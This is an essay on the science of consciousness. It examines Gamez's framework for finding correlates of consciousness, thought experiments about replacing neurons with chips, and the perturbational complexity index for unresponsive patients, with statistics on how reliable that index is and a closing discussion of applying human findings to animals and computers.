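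Block replies that reports are not a gold standard and that scientists should choose the simplest theory that fits all the evidence. Physicists draw conclusions about electrons too distant to observe, and he sees no reason to treat consciousness differently. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists have independent evidence that distant electrons resemble nearby ones, while the dispute here is over whether unreported brain activity resembles reported activity in the relevant way.

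He also argues that animals can give evidence of what they see without reporting on their own minds. Gamez can accept this, because his definition of a c-report can already include a monkey's choice of button.

### Why a missing report cannot settle the correlation

Gamez accepts that phenomenal and access consciousness might be separable in principle, and he does not claim to have refuted Block. His assumption that every experience is available for report applies only during experiments on correlates, which he thinks could not proceed without it. Elsewhere he considers inaccessible experience "possible, even likely", and suggests that researchers could use the correlates they find to predict it in brain-damaged patients, infants or animals.

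But Gamez's assumption affects which correlates they find. Suppose that feedback between visual areas occurs in 80 of 100 trials, and that in 50 of those 80 the information also enters the workspace. The subject reports seeing something in exactly those 50 trials. On Gamez's assumption, she had the experience only in those 50. Entry into the workspace therefore correlates perfectly with the experience, while the feedback does not, because it also occurred in 30 trials without the experience.

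If Block is right that the feedback is enough, she had the experience 80 times. The feedback then correlates perfectly with the experience, but entry into the workspace does not, because 30 of those 80 trials lacked it. The brain recordings and the reports are identical in both cases, so the result depends only on whether researchers count the 30 trials without a report as trials without an experience.

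Running more trials wouldn't help, because researchers who made the wrong choice would misclassify the same kind of trial every time. A perfect correlation in such an experiment is a perfect correlation with experience only if subjects had no experience in any of the trials where they didn't report one.

The mistake would be more serious when researchers try to rule consciousness out. If Block is right and they wrongly choose entry into the workspace, every trial with that feature still includes the experience, so they could keep using it as a sign of consciousness in healthy brains. But they would miss experiences that occur without it. If Gamez is right and they wrongly choose the feedback, they would attribute experiences to brains that have none.

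The distinction between type A and type B correlates doesn't settle this dispute. Feedback in the visual cortex can help cause a report when its information enters the workspace, so it could be type A even if it doesn't always cause one. Gamez excludes it because he separately assumes that every experience in an experiment is available for report.

This also limits what he can later predict about unreportable experience. If researchers count the 30 trials as unconscious, they have already rejected feedback alone as the correlate set. They could still infer a hidden experience in a patient whose brain contains the full set but whose route from there to speech is damaged, but not in a patient who has the feedback without the workspace, which is the sort of case Block has in mind.

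## Replacing neurons with chips: features that experiments cannot vary

Even if researchers agreed on how to treat trials without reports, they would still have to vary every feature that might belong to the correlate set. In Gamez's imaginary study of the woman who sees a square, hears a tone and gets a shock, they would have to test the firing pattern with and without blood, glia and every other candidate. Gamez thinks our intuitions about which candidates matter are useless, so he would start with everything in the brain that meets his constraints.

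### Two years of tests, or twenty-one tests

With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Testing one a minute, day and night, would take about two years. Testing each 300 times, to rule out exception rates above about 1 percent, would take about 600 years.

If each experience has exactly one correlate set and nothing inhibits the experience, an experimenter can find the set with only 21 observations. The experimenter starts with a brain that has all 20 features and removes them one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. The experience disappears only when the missing feature belongs to the set. In the four-feature example, removing W or X from the full system ends state 1, while removing Y or Z leaves it unchanged.

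The shortcut fails if an experience has two correlate sets, like the pain that occurs with either Y alone or W and X together. If the experimenter removed any one feature from the full system, the pain would remain, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that none of the four features mattered.

Even the short version requires the experimenter to remove something from a person's brain and then believe the person's report, so the number of combinations may not be the main difficulty.

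### Natural and unnatural experiments

Gamez calls an experiment "natural" if the subject's brain remains a platinum standard system (one that researchers assume to be conscious) throughout. In an "unnatural" experiment, the brain stops being such a system, and the assumptions that let researchers treat behaviour as a measurement of consciousness no longer apply.

In Gamez's examples, shaving the head of a man called Brian and smearing chocolate sauce on his face doesn't affect how his brain works, so his reports still count. Giving him 5 milligrams of LSD does affect it. Recording from his brain with electrodes draws a little energy out of it, but Gamez still counts this as natural because the amount is tiny compared with the energy that parts of the brain exchange with each other.

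Removing glia, exchanging haemoglobin for an artificial substitute and replacing neurons with chips are all unnatural, and Gamez concludes that such experiments can't identify correlate sets or test theories of consciousness. Better surgery would not help, because even if a surgeon removed a patient's glia perfectly and she said that the red square looked the same, the surgeon wouldn't know whether the operation had broken the link between her reports and her experience.

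Ordinary variation can help researchers test some features. Healthy people differ in how much haemoglobin they have, and if their experiences didn't vary with the amount, researchers could conclude that the exact amount within that range doesn't matter. But they would learn nothing about a brain with no haemoglobin.

Gamez accepts some altered brains case by case. For example, he would accept a brain under anaesthetic if researchers examined how the drug works and found that it doesn't affect memory or reporting. If memory and reporting work, a subject who reports nothing is less likely to have had an experience she couldn't report. This reasoning doesn't extend to a patient whose implant leaves memory and reporting intact, because the risk is that she reports an experience she didn't have, and a working reporting system doesn't reduce that risk.

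Gamez also suggests practising the search for correlates on a computer simulation of a human brain, which researchers could rewind and rewire. But he doesn't count the simulation's reports as measurements of consciousness, because a simulation is not a platinum standard system. So researchers could vary every feature of the simulation, but they couldn't learn from the results which features correlate with consciousness.

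### A report that could not have been different

Some philosophers have discussed replacing brain tissue with chips as a test of whether consciousness depends on the brain's functions or on its biological material. Suppose surgeons replace part of a patient's visual cortex with a chip that, like the implant in the unfolding argument, receives and sends the same signals as the old tissue. After the operation, the patient looks at a red square, presses the right button and says that the colour is as vivid as before. This might seem to show that the lost neurons were not part of the correlate set.

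Gamez thinks nothing follows about her consciousness. Before the operation, researchers trusted her reports because of what they assumed about normal adult brains, but they have made no such assumptions about a brain that is part silicon.

Another problem doesn't depend on Gamez's framework. She will say that she sees red whether the chip preserves her experience of red or removes it, because her speech areas receive the same signals either way. Her report confirms that the chip works as designed, but it has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so by Bayes's rule it can't change the odds between them. A researcher who began 50 percent confident that the experience would survive should still be 50 percent confident after hearing the report.

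Gamez argues that a patient with a functionally equivalent chip would not notice if half her visual field disappeared, although most of us feel sure that we would. His reason is that noticing would change what she thought or said, and the chip rules out such changes. He compares her to people with anosognosia, who are unaware of their own disability. Some of them are blind but insist that they can see. Other people can discover their mistake because their sight really has failed, but nobody could discover the chip patient's mistake, because she would still respond correctly to everything in front of her.

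*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) considers a person whose neurons are all gradually replaced in this way. His consciousness might vanish suddenly at some threshold, fade away or persist. Functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on its material, expect it to persist. Tononi and Koch's views imply that it fades. The paper then supposes that the subject himself supports integrated information theory but still insists that he is conscious. To resolve the conflict with his theory, he could, for example, withdraw that claim or stop opposing functionalism. The choice is awkward for him, but it gives researchers no new evidence, because if the chips are equivalent, he will choose whatever he would have chosen with his old neurons and the same information.

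### Fading and dancing experiences

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued that the experience would survive. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He defends the principle that systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, have the same experiences, which he calls "organizational invariance". A description of a functional organisation lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the input. Replacing neurons one by one with equivalent chips preserves all of this. The feedforward implant in the unfolding argument preserves only the inputs and outputs, so Chalmers's principle doesn't cover it.

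Chalmers first supposes that the principle is false and that a silicon copy of him would have no experience. Between him and the copy there is a series of systems, each with a few more chips than the last. If consciousness vanished at a single step, then swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. He finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

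If consciousness faded instead, some system partway through the replacement would have faint experiences. Chalmers calls this system Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and complains of a throbbing headache, just as Chalmers would, but he experiences only a pale pink and a slight twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case the silicon copy is conscious too.

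The philosopher John Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might know that he was going blind and listen in horror as his own voice said, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that the horrified thought would need some physical basis. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and it would be strange if the chips supported a new belief while performing the functions of the neurons they replaced. He also denies that patients who are unaware of their blindness are a precedent for Joe, because their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

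This argument would show only that the silicon copy has experiences. They might still differ from ours, so that the copy sees blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, he divides the replacement into ten steps. The difference between red and blue is too great to consist of ten changes that are each too small to notice, so at least one step must involve a noticeable difference. Chalmers imagines that a surgeon connects the chips for that step to his brain as a backup circuit, with a switch that selects either the circuit or the neurons it copies. Whenever someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk changes from looking red to looking blue, or back. His experiences "dance", but he notices nothing, despite paying full attention.

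Chalmers considers this even less plausible than Joe's situation. He adds that the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job. If such details could alter experience, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing.

The principle is narrower than it may sound. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it would still be true if the laws of nature prevented anything but neurons, glia and similar cells from having the right organisation. Chalmers also acknowledges that the thought experiments leave some gaps, such as differences in colour too slight for anyone to notice.

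### What the thought experiments can show

Chalmers presents these as arguments about plausibility, not proof. He sees no point in performing the switch experiment, since everyone knows he would report seeing a constant red. He thinks it would be hard to seriously dispute that report, but if the report was certain in advance, it adds no evidence. His case therefore depends on the general principle that a rational person who is paying attention will notice a large change in experience.

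Gamez makes two objections. The first is that the argument assumes we can imagine how consciousness and the brain are related, and he denies that we can. This does not seem decisive, because Chalmers claims only that a rational person would not be so badly mistaken. He doesn't claim to picture how a neuron produces redness.

Gamez's other objection is that replacing even one neuron might alter an experience, because a single neuron can represent an abstract concept or contribute significantly to a group's activity. This is a good answer to anyone who says that one neuron can't matter because neurons die all the time. But Chalmers's chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so it would affect the rest of the brain in the same way. The replacement would change the experience only if the neuron's material mattered, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

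A better objection is that all our evidence for Chalmers's principle comes from ordinary brains, in which experience and function change together. When people become drowsy, for example, their experience fades and they respond more slowly. Nobody has observed a case in which function stayed exactly the same while experience might have changed. Someone who doubts what the full silicon copy says about its experience has little reason to trust Joe, whose reports come partly from the same kind of chips.

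Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that the switching argument equivocates. The word "notice" certainly can mean two things here. If noticing a change means forming a new judgement about it, the circuit's design prevents that, so the subject's failure to notice isn't surprising. If it means that the experience feels different from one moment to the next, the subject's calm report doesn't show that it felt the same.

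The thought experiments make it harder to deny that the chips preserve experience, because anyone who denies it has to accept that someone like Joe is possible. They give us a reason to favour Chalmers's view, but they don't measure anyone's consciousness.

### A doubt that no experiment could remove

Gamez says we don't know what happens to the patient's experience. Others say the chip would alter or end it because consciousness requires biology, a view known as biological naturalism. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide this view into two versions, which they label Type A and Type B. These labels are unrelated to Gamez's types of correlate.

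On one version, biological tissue can process information in ways that nothing else can, and consciousness depends on this ability. Klatzmann and Doerig think researchers can test this. Suppose a biologist claims that consciousness requires a certain way of combining signals within a neuron. She would have to show that people lose consciousness when their neurons stop combining signals this way, and that no machine could combine signals this way. Klatzmann and Doerig say supporters have so far offered evidence for one of these claims about a given feature, but not both.

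On the other version, a machine could process information exactly as the brain does and still be unconscious because it is made of the wrong material. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this. As in the unfolding argument, the patient's reports stay the same after chips replace the neurons. Anyone who dismisses those reports because the chips are silicon must dismiss all later reports too, which makes consciousness impossible to measure. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that the view might be true but call it "scientifically inert".

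Klatzmann and Doerig think that medicine is approaching such cases. Researchers have implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient and produced simple visual experiences. The only evidence for those experiences is the patient's reports, and Klatzmann and Doerig argue that a defender of the biological view would always have to doubt the patient. This example is weaker than the chip, though, because the electrodes stimulate living cortex, much as signals from the eyes would, so the correlate of the experience may still be entirely biological. Someone who thinks that neurons are essential could accept these reports and doubt only those that depend on a chip in place of neurons.

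The argument about the chip is right that the patient's reports can't show that her experience has gone. They also can't show that it remains, because she would make the same reports either way. Researchers could trust her, and it would be hard to live alongside her without doing so, but they would be relying on an untested assumption about silicon.

Gamez recognises that researchers could add brains with chips to their list of platinum standard systems, which would turn the operation into a natural experiment. He says that adding them is equivalent to assuming functionalism. That is slightly too strong, because researchers could assume that a patient with a small implant is conscious without assuming that the implant contributes to her experience. But if they also assume that her reports track all of her experience, as Gamez's framework requires, then her unchanged reports imply that little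 or nothing in her experience has changed, and the result follows from the decision to trust the reports.

### When one feature is present in every brain

In the four-feature example, let W and X be parts of a firing pattern, and let Z be the biological material of the neurons, which every normal human brain has. Of the sixteen possible combinations, researchers can then observe only the eight that include Z.

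| Features present | State 1 occurs | W and X both present | W, X and Z all present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | no | no | no |
| Y, Z | no | no | no |
| X, Z | no | no | no |
| X, Y, Z | no | no | no |
| W, Z | no | no | no |
| W, Y, Z | no | no | no |
| W, X, Z | yes | yes | yes |
| W, X, Y, Z | yes | yes | yes |

The last three columns are identical, so the sets {W, X} and {W, X, Z} both correlate perfectly with state 1. Repeating the trials would strengthen the evidence for both sets equally. Their predictions differ for only two of the eight unobserved combinations, the ones in which W and X occur without Z (with or without Y). State 1 occurs in these two combinations if {W, X} is the correlate set, but not if {W, X, Z} is.

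The number of correlate sets that fit the data equally well doubles with each constant feature. If five of 20 features are present in every healthy brain, researchers can observe at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, about 3 percent of the total. Adding any of those five features to the correlate set doesn't change its fit, so 2⁵ = 32 sets fit equally well.

Gamez gives an example from existing research. Several studies have found that a magnetic pulse produces more widespread and varied brain activity in conscious subjects than in unconscious ones. He points out that these results fit two hypotheses. A pattern of information might be the correlate whatever material holds it, or it might be the correlate only when neurons produce it.

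A correlate set has to be minimal, so researchers might choose {W, X} because it is smaller. If they had observed all sixteen combinations, they would have a good reason to leave Z out, since state 1 occurs when W and X are present without Z. If they had observed only eight, they would have no evidence that Z is unnecessary, because Z was present in all eight.

Gamez's definition doesn't justify this choice. He uses "minimal" to exclude features that could be removed without altering or ending the experience. Nobody has removed Z, so researchers don't know whether it is one of those features. Yet his standard for choosing a theory would favour leaving Z out, because he would accept the most compact and accurate theory that passes the tests. A theory without Z is more compact and equally accurate in every brain researchers can test.

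Leaving out Z is acceptable under Chalmers's definition, which covers only normal brains, where W and X are sufficient for state 1. Kleiner lets researchers decide which subjects to include, and he expects their choice to make a huge difference to which correlate they find. Gamez expects the same experience to occur wherever a correlate set does, even outside a brain, so for him leaving out Z amounts to claiming that the experience can occur without biological neurons.

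Keeping Z in the set by default would be no better. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that every conscious system we know of lives on Earth, but this doesn't show that consciousness is impossible elsewhere. Gamez could exclude location because it isn't an intrinsic property, but that reason doesn't apply to carbon, haemoglobin or the material of neurons. A set that included every feature that all healthy brains share might never occur in anything else.

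Researchers could instead keep both sets and draw only the conclusions that follow from both. If a system has W, X and Z, both sets imply that state 1 occurs. If it lacks W or X, both imply that state 1 is absent. If it has W and X but not Z, researchers can't tell from the data whether state 1 occurs. To find out, they would need a system that has W and X without Z and whose reports they already have reason to trust, and no normal human brain meets both conditions.

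## Unresponsive patients: a brain index with a perfect score on its test group

Some people open their eyes after a coma but never respond to anyone. Their brains contain ordinary neurons, so the doubts about silicon don't apply. But these patients give no reports to check a measurement against, so researchers can only apply what they have learned from healthy brains.

In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) designed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to measure whether someone is conscious at all, whatever they are experiencing. They started from the idea, shared with integrated information theory, that the areas of a conscious brain must affect one another yet behave differently from one another.

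### From a magnetic pulse to a number

A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which sets off activity in a patch of cortex. EEG electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. The experimenters repeat the pulse about 200 times and average the recordings.

A computer then estimates which places in the cortex produced the voltages and builds a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the pulse produced statistically significant activity at that place and moment, and 0 otherwise.

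The next step is to compress the grid, much as a computer shrinks a file. The Lempel-Ziv method cuts a string of digits into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The string 0101010101010101 gives three pieces: 0, then 1, then a long repeat of what came before. The string 0001101001000101 is just as long but gives six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. More pieces mean the pattern is harder to compress.

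A grid that is nearly all zeros compresses well whatever its pattern, so the researchers correct for the share of ones. If the grid has *L* cells, a share *p* of them are ones, and compression gives *c* pieces, then

PCI = (*c* × log₂ *L*) ÷ (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A random grid with the same share of ones would score about 1, and a very repetitive grid would score close to 0.

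One subject's results illustrate what the score depends on. When the subject was awake, a pulse set off a chain of responses in many areas at different times, and the PCI was 0.51. During non-REM sleep early in the night, when experience tends to fade, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A much stronger pulse during this sleep activated large parts of the cortex, but they all responded in roughly the same way, so the pattern compressed well and the PCI was still only 0.23.

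The pulse also helps exclude noise. Random noise and muscle activity are hard to compress, so an ordinary EEG recording could score high because of them. The researchers keep only the activity that reliably follows the pulse, so they mostly measure what brain areas produce by affecting one another.

### The first results

Casali and colleagues measured 32 healthy people while they were awake, and 24 of them again during non-REM sleep or under an anaesthetic. They also measured 20 patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some signs, though these often come and go. The two locked-in patients were aware but could communicate reliably only by moving their eyes up and down.

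| Group | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Healthy, non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Healthy, midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Healthy, xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Healthy, deep propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Locked-in | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
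| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

No healthy person scored between 0.31 and 0.44 when fully awake or unconscious, so a cutoff anywhere in that gap would have separated the two conditions perfectly. But many patients scored inside the gap. A cutoff of 0.40 would have classified a large share of the minimally conscious measurements as unconscious, since their average was 0.39. A cutoff of 0.31 would have classified all of them as conscious, but the lowest was 0.32, and a margin of 0.01 is small when scores within each patient group typically varied by about 0.04 or 0.05.

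The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for tests on new and larger samples. Their patients all had stable diagnoses, and an index may do better on clear cases than on the doubtful ones where doctors need it most. With 24 unconscious healthy people and no overlap, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 12 percent on the rate of exceptions. Here *n* is the number of people, not the 42 measurements the researchers took from them.

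### A hundred percent on 150 people

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, used a benchmark group of 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. The conscious cases included healthy people aged 18 to 80 and brain-injured patients who were awake and able to communicate. They also included people who didn't respond during REM sleep or under ketamine but described vivid experiences when they woke. The unconscious cases were people who reported no experience after non-REM sleep or after anaesthesia with midazolam, xenon or propofol.

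The dreamers and the ketamine group are the most informative cases. They were as unresponsive as the people under propofol, so if PCI measured only responsiveness, they would have scored low too. Casarotto and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.31 separated every conscious case from every unconscious one.

They chose the cutoff that best divided these cases, then reported how well it divided the same cases, which usually makes a test look more accurate than it will be on new people. However, 0.31 was also the highest unconscious score in 2013, so the cutoff is probably not an accident of one sample, unless the two samples shared many people. But a cutoff set at the highest unconscious score so far leaves little room for error. If that score is the highest among 24 people and a 25th comes from the same population, the chance that the 25th scores higher is 1 in 25, or 4 percent.

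The 3/*n* rule doesn't account for a cutoff chosen afterwards, so the bound it gives here is optimistic. Even if all 150 people had supplied an unconscious case, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 2 percent. Fewer did, because the brain-injured patients supplied only conscious cases, so the bound is higher. With 50 unconscious people, for example, it would be 6 percent.

The benchmark also depends on memory. Gamez asks whether midazolam, xenon and propofol remove experience or only stop people from moving, remembering and reporting. Midazolam is well known for causing amnesia. If some people had experiences under it and forgot them, researchers counted conscious cases as unconscious, and the perfect score shows only that the index separates remembered experience from experience that was forgotten or absent. Scores were similar in dreamless sleep and under the three drugs, which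 work in different ways, so one drug's side effects are less likely to explain the result, although people forget dreams as well.

### What the score has to do with reports

A computer calculates the score after the recording, so the score is type B. As with phi, Gamez would accept a correlate set based on PCI if that set were a physical pattern in neurons. But the complex response that the computer compresses occurs only because somebody delivered a pulse. The subject was conscious before the pulse and would have been conscious without it, so the response is not part of the correlate of her experience.

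A more plausible type A correlate is ongoing activity in the network that makes such a response possible. The connections that spread the effects of the pulse could also carry information from visual areas to the areas that control speech in ordinary life. PCI would then be a sign of this activity, just as the late blood-flow pattern is a sign of firing in visual neurons, but the activity would affect PCI through the skull, the electrodes and the software.

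A type B sign is reliable only while its own route works. In the healthy people tested in 2013, the score didn't depend significantly on which of five cortical areas the pulse reached, how strong the pulse was, or whether the subject's eyes were open. Anyone who had studied only these people would have concluded that the coil's position hardly matters.

Where the pulse is aimed matters a great deal in patients. *On the Cerebral Origin of EEG Responses to TMS* (2015) describes a patient whose EEG showed no response when the pulse was aimed at the damaged hemisphere but a clear response when it was aimed at the healthy one. Another patient responded only when the pulse avoided the damaged areas. Healthy controls always responded. If experimenters had aimed only at the damaged tissue, they would have learned nothing about the rest of either patient's brain. More tests on healthy people would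 not have revealed this problem, because it doesn't occur in them.

Casali and colleagues give the same warning and recommend using brain images to steer the coil away from damaged cortex. Researchers also usually keep a patient's highest score from the sites they test, so one bad site doesn't decide the result. This makes misses less likely but also gives each patient several chances to exceed the cutoff. The benchmark's false-alarm rate applies to patients only if the unconscious people in the benchmark had a similar number of chances.

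Ordinary EEG rhythms fail in a similar way. Some brain-injured patients show signs of awareness despite having the slow waves that usually accompany deep sleep and anaesthesia in healthy people. By contrast, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, reports that PCI detects consciousness equally well whatever the background rhythm. PCI's link to the underlying activity therefore seems more reliable than that of slow waves, though it still fails when the pulse lands on dead tissue.

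### Applying the cutoff to patients

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to 81 patients outside the benchmark group. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7 percent) scored above it. This is better evidence than the benchmark result, because the researchers had already fixed the cutoff and the patients had damaged brains. With two misses in 38, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 16 percent.

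Of the 43 patients in a vegetative state, nine also scored above the cutoff, in the same range as the conscious people in the benchmark. In 2013, none of the six patients in a vegetative state did. That is unsurprising in such a small group. If 21 percent of these patients have high scores, a group of six will include no high scorers about a quarter of the time.

The nine patients might have been conscious without showing it, or the index might have been wrong. If all nine were false alarms, the false-alarm rate in these patients would be at least 21 percent, several times the upper bound from even 50 unconscious healthy people. But nobody has measured the rate in damaged brains. The unconscious people in the benchmark all had healthy brains, because researchers need a later report to confirm that someone was unconscious, and these patients couldn't give one. Casarotto and colleagues say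 only that the nine "may retain a capacity for consciousness". A cortex that responds in a complex way when stimulated might not do anything comparable on its own.

### Why a high score is worth more than a low one

On the published figures, high and low scores both look informative. Suppose 250 of 1,000 unresponsive patients are conscious, and the index gives a high score to 95 percent of them and 6 percent of the others. About 237 conscious patients and 45 unconscious ones score high, so a patient with a high score has an 84 percent chance of being conscious. Only 13 conscious patients score low, along with 705 unconscious ones, so a patient with a low score has about a 2 percent chance of being conscious.

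Now suppose that injuries break the link in some patients, perhaps because the pulse never reaches healthy cortex, so the index misses a third of the conscious ones. The chance that a patient with a high score is conscious changes little, to 79 percent, but the chance for a patient with a low score rises to about 11 percent, roughly six times what it was.

A false-alarm rate of 20 percent would weaken the high scores more, reducing the 84 percent to about 61. The case for trusting high scores more than low ones therefore depends on how each kind of error could arise. Researchers know how damaged tissue can hide the activity of a conscious brain, and they have seen the response disappear in individual patients. It is harder to see how a damaged and unconscious brain would produce a response that is both widespread and varied, since in healthy people the response becomes local or uniform when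 they lose consciousness.

A low score is also weaker evidence because the index is supposed to cover every kind of experience, while the waking, dreaming and ketamine experiences in the benchmark all came from people who could describe them later. A patient with one surviving island of cortex might have some simple experience that needs far less complexity. The benchmark doesn't rule this out, because it could not have included her.

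The index also doesn't show what a patient experiences. A high score gives a doctor a reason to treat the patient as someone who might feel pain, but it doesn't show whether the patient is in pain.

### Later tests

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, tested the index at a neurology centre in Moscow. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2016 study, so the test was not fully independent.

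More recent work supports the general idea more than it tests the cutoff. The 2026 expert review still bases its favourable verdict on the large benchmark and the studies of severely injured patients. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) takes its PCI values from earlier studies, so it provides no new check on them. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) used a different measure and found that responses to magnetic pulses were simpler in patients than in healthy people. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of unconsciousness from those of brain injury, because the two groups differ in both.

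The list of drugs also has gaps. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)* (2025), the plan for a trial of the common sedative dexmedetomidine in healthy volunteers, describes the drug's effect on these complexity measures as unknown, especially while people are unresponsive. The drug would be a useful test because researchers could compare a prediction from the existing cutoff with what the volunteers report afterwards.

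### Patients who follow commands only in a scanner

Some unresponsive patients can still report, by imagining a game of tennis when a doctor asks them to. If the matching brain activity starts and stops as instructed, the patient has probably heard, understood and decided to comply. Unlike in Gamez's example of a blood-flow pattern, researchers don't need to know that this activity correlates with consciousness, because the patient is using it to answer, as she would use a button.

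Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 241 patients who showed no observable response to commands. About 60 of them (25 percent) did respond on EEG or functional MRI. Such stillness would count as a c-report of no consciousness in a healthy person, but in these patients it was almost certainly misleading, so a failed bedside test does little to rule out consciousness.

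A failed scanner test is also weak evidence of unconsciousness. The patient has to hear, understand and remember the instruction, then keep up the task long enough to produce a signal. Patients who are conscious but deaf, confused, exhausted or unable to understand language may fail, and even some locked-in patients do. If the test detects only half of conscious patients, about 120 of the 241 patients were conscious, including 60 of the 181 who failed, or one in three. If it detects 80 percent, about 15 of those 181 were conscious, or one in twelve. We can't tell from the proportion who pass which detection rate is right.

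PCI avoids this difficulty because the patient doesn't have to do anything, and researchers could use the two methods to check each other. In 2013, Casali and colleagues proposed measuring PCI in patients who seem vegetative but respond to instructions in a scanner. If sixty such patients all scored above 0.31, the upper bound on the rate at which the index misses people like them would be about 5 percent. Researchers can't check for false alarms in the same way, because no task lets a patient demonstrate that she is unconscious.

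## Animals and computers: applying correlates found in human brains

An unresponsive patient has a human brain, but an octopus's brain has a very different layout, and a computer has no brain tissue. Gamez's framework starts with normal adult humans, so unless researchers make further assumptions, everything it implies about octopuses and computers comes from theories they have tested on people.

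### Predictions and deductions

In *Predictions and Deductions about Consciousness*, another chapter of his 2018 book, Gamez distinguishes two uses of a theory. A prediction is about a system whose reports researchers already accept. They measure a person's brain, use the theory to work out what the person should be experiencing, and compare this with the person's report. They can also start from a report of a red rectangle, work out which firing pattern should accompany that experience, and look for the pattern in the brain.

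A deduction involves the same calculation, but researchers have no report to compare the result with. Gamez's example is a severed head whose EEG is silent for a couple of minutes and then shows a wave of activity for twenty seconds. He cites a study of rats that found a similar wave about 50 seconds after decapitation. A theory could imply that the head was conscious during the wave, but nobody could check this without a believable report, however much physical data they had.

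A deduction is at most as reliable as the theory behind it, and some deductions have better support than others. Gamez calls everything in a system apart from the correlate set its "physical context". Suppose a theory links pain to certain firing patterns in adults. An infant's neurons have roughly the same context as an adult's, with similar blood, glia and fluid around them, so Gamez calls a deduction about the infant "conservative" and considers it as reliable as the theory. He calls a deduction about a snail, or about neurons in a dish, "liberal" because some of those materials are missing. He tentatively classes deductions about bats as conservative and those about octopuses and robots as liberal.

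The context matters because researchers can't show that a correlate set is complete. A firing pattern alone and the same pattern with haemoglobin fit the human data equally well. An infant also has haemoglobin, so both sets lead to the same conclusion about whether it is conscious. An octopus carries oxygen with a different, copper-containing protein, so the two sets could lead to opposite conclusions.

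Gamez expects all well-tested theories to agree about conservative cases, because otherwise someone could devise an experiment to decide between them. That seems too optimistic, because a theory based on slow EEG waves and one based on the response to a magnetic pulse could agree about every healthy brain and still disagree about brain-injured patients who have slow waves but a complex response to the pulse.

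He could answer that an injured brain has a different context, since his definition covers certain patterns as well as materials. But he lists damaged brains among his conservative cases. He admits that the idea needs a statistical definition of how much normal brains vary, which he leaves to future research at the end of *Human and Machine Consciousness* (2018).

### What counts as a neuron

To look for a correlate in an octopus or a machine, researchers need to describe it without mentioning the brain. Chemists can specify exactly what it takes for an object to contain carbon, wherever the object is. But biologists usually identify neurons partly by their location. Gamez points out that they look for a certain kind of cell in an animal's brain, and their definition only has to separate neurons from the other cells there.

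Such a definition doesn't settle whether a cell is a neuron if it has lost its nucleus, has a chrome skeleton and rests at 100 volts. A real neuron rests at less than a tenth of a volt. Gamez also imagines a series of cells between a neuron and a liver cell, with no clear point at which the neurons stop. If researchers found that pain correlates with activity in neurons, they couldn't say whether a synthetic unit with half of a neuron's properties counts as a neuron. Gamez concludes that they could make inferences only about systems similar to normal human brains.

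Writing a precise definition would be easier than choosing the right one. One definition might require a cell membrane, while another might require only a unit that fires when its input passes a threshold. Every neuron in a healthy brain satisfies both, so human experiments would support both equally. Only the second would include a silicon unit that fires at a threshold, and no normal brain contains one. A precise definition therefore makes a claim about machines definite without providing evidence that it is true.

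### Three possible correlates in three systems

Suppose healthy people feel a certain sharp pain when and only when three things occur together in their brains: a pattern in the electromagnetic field, a pattern of activity in biological neurons, and a computation. The neurons produce the field and carry out the computation, so the three never occur separately in a healthy brain. Any one of them might be the correlate set.

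The table shows what each possibility implies about this pain in an octopus, in a conventional computer that simulates a human brain in pain, and in a chip that reproduces the electrical fields of such a brain.

| Correlate set | Octopus | Computer simulating a brain | Chip reproducing the brain's fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pattern | Undecided | Ruled out | Ruled in |
| Activity in biological neurons | Undecided | Ruled out | Ruled out |
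| Computation | Undecided | Ruled in, if a digital machine can perform it | Undecided |

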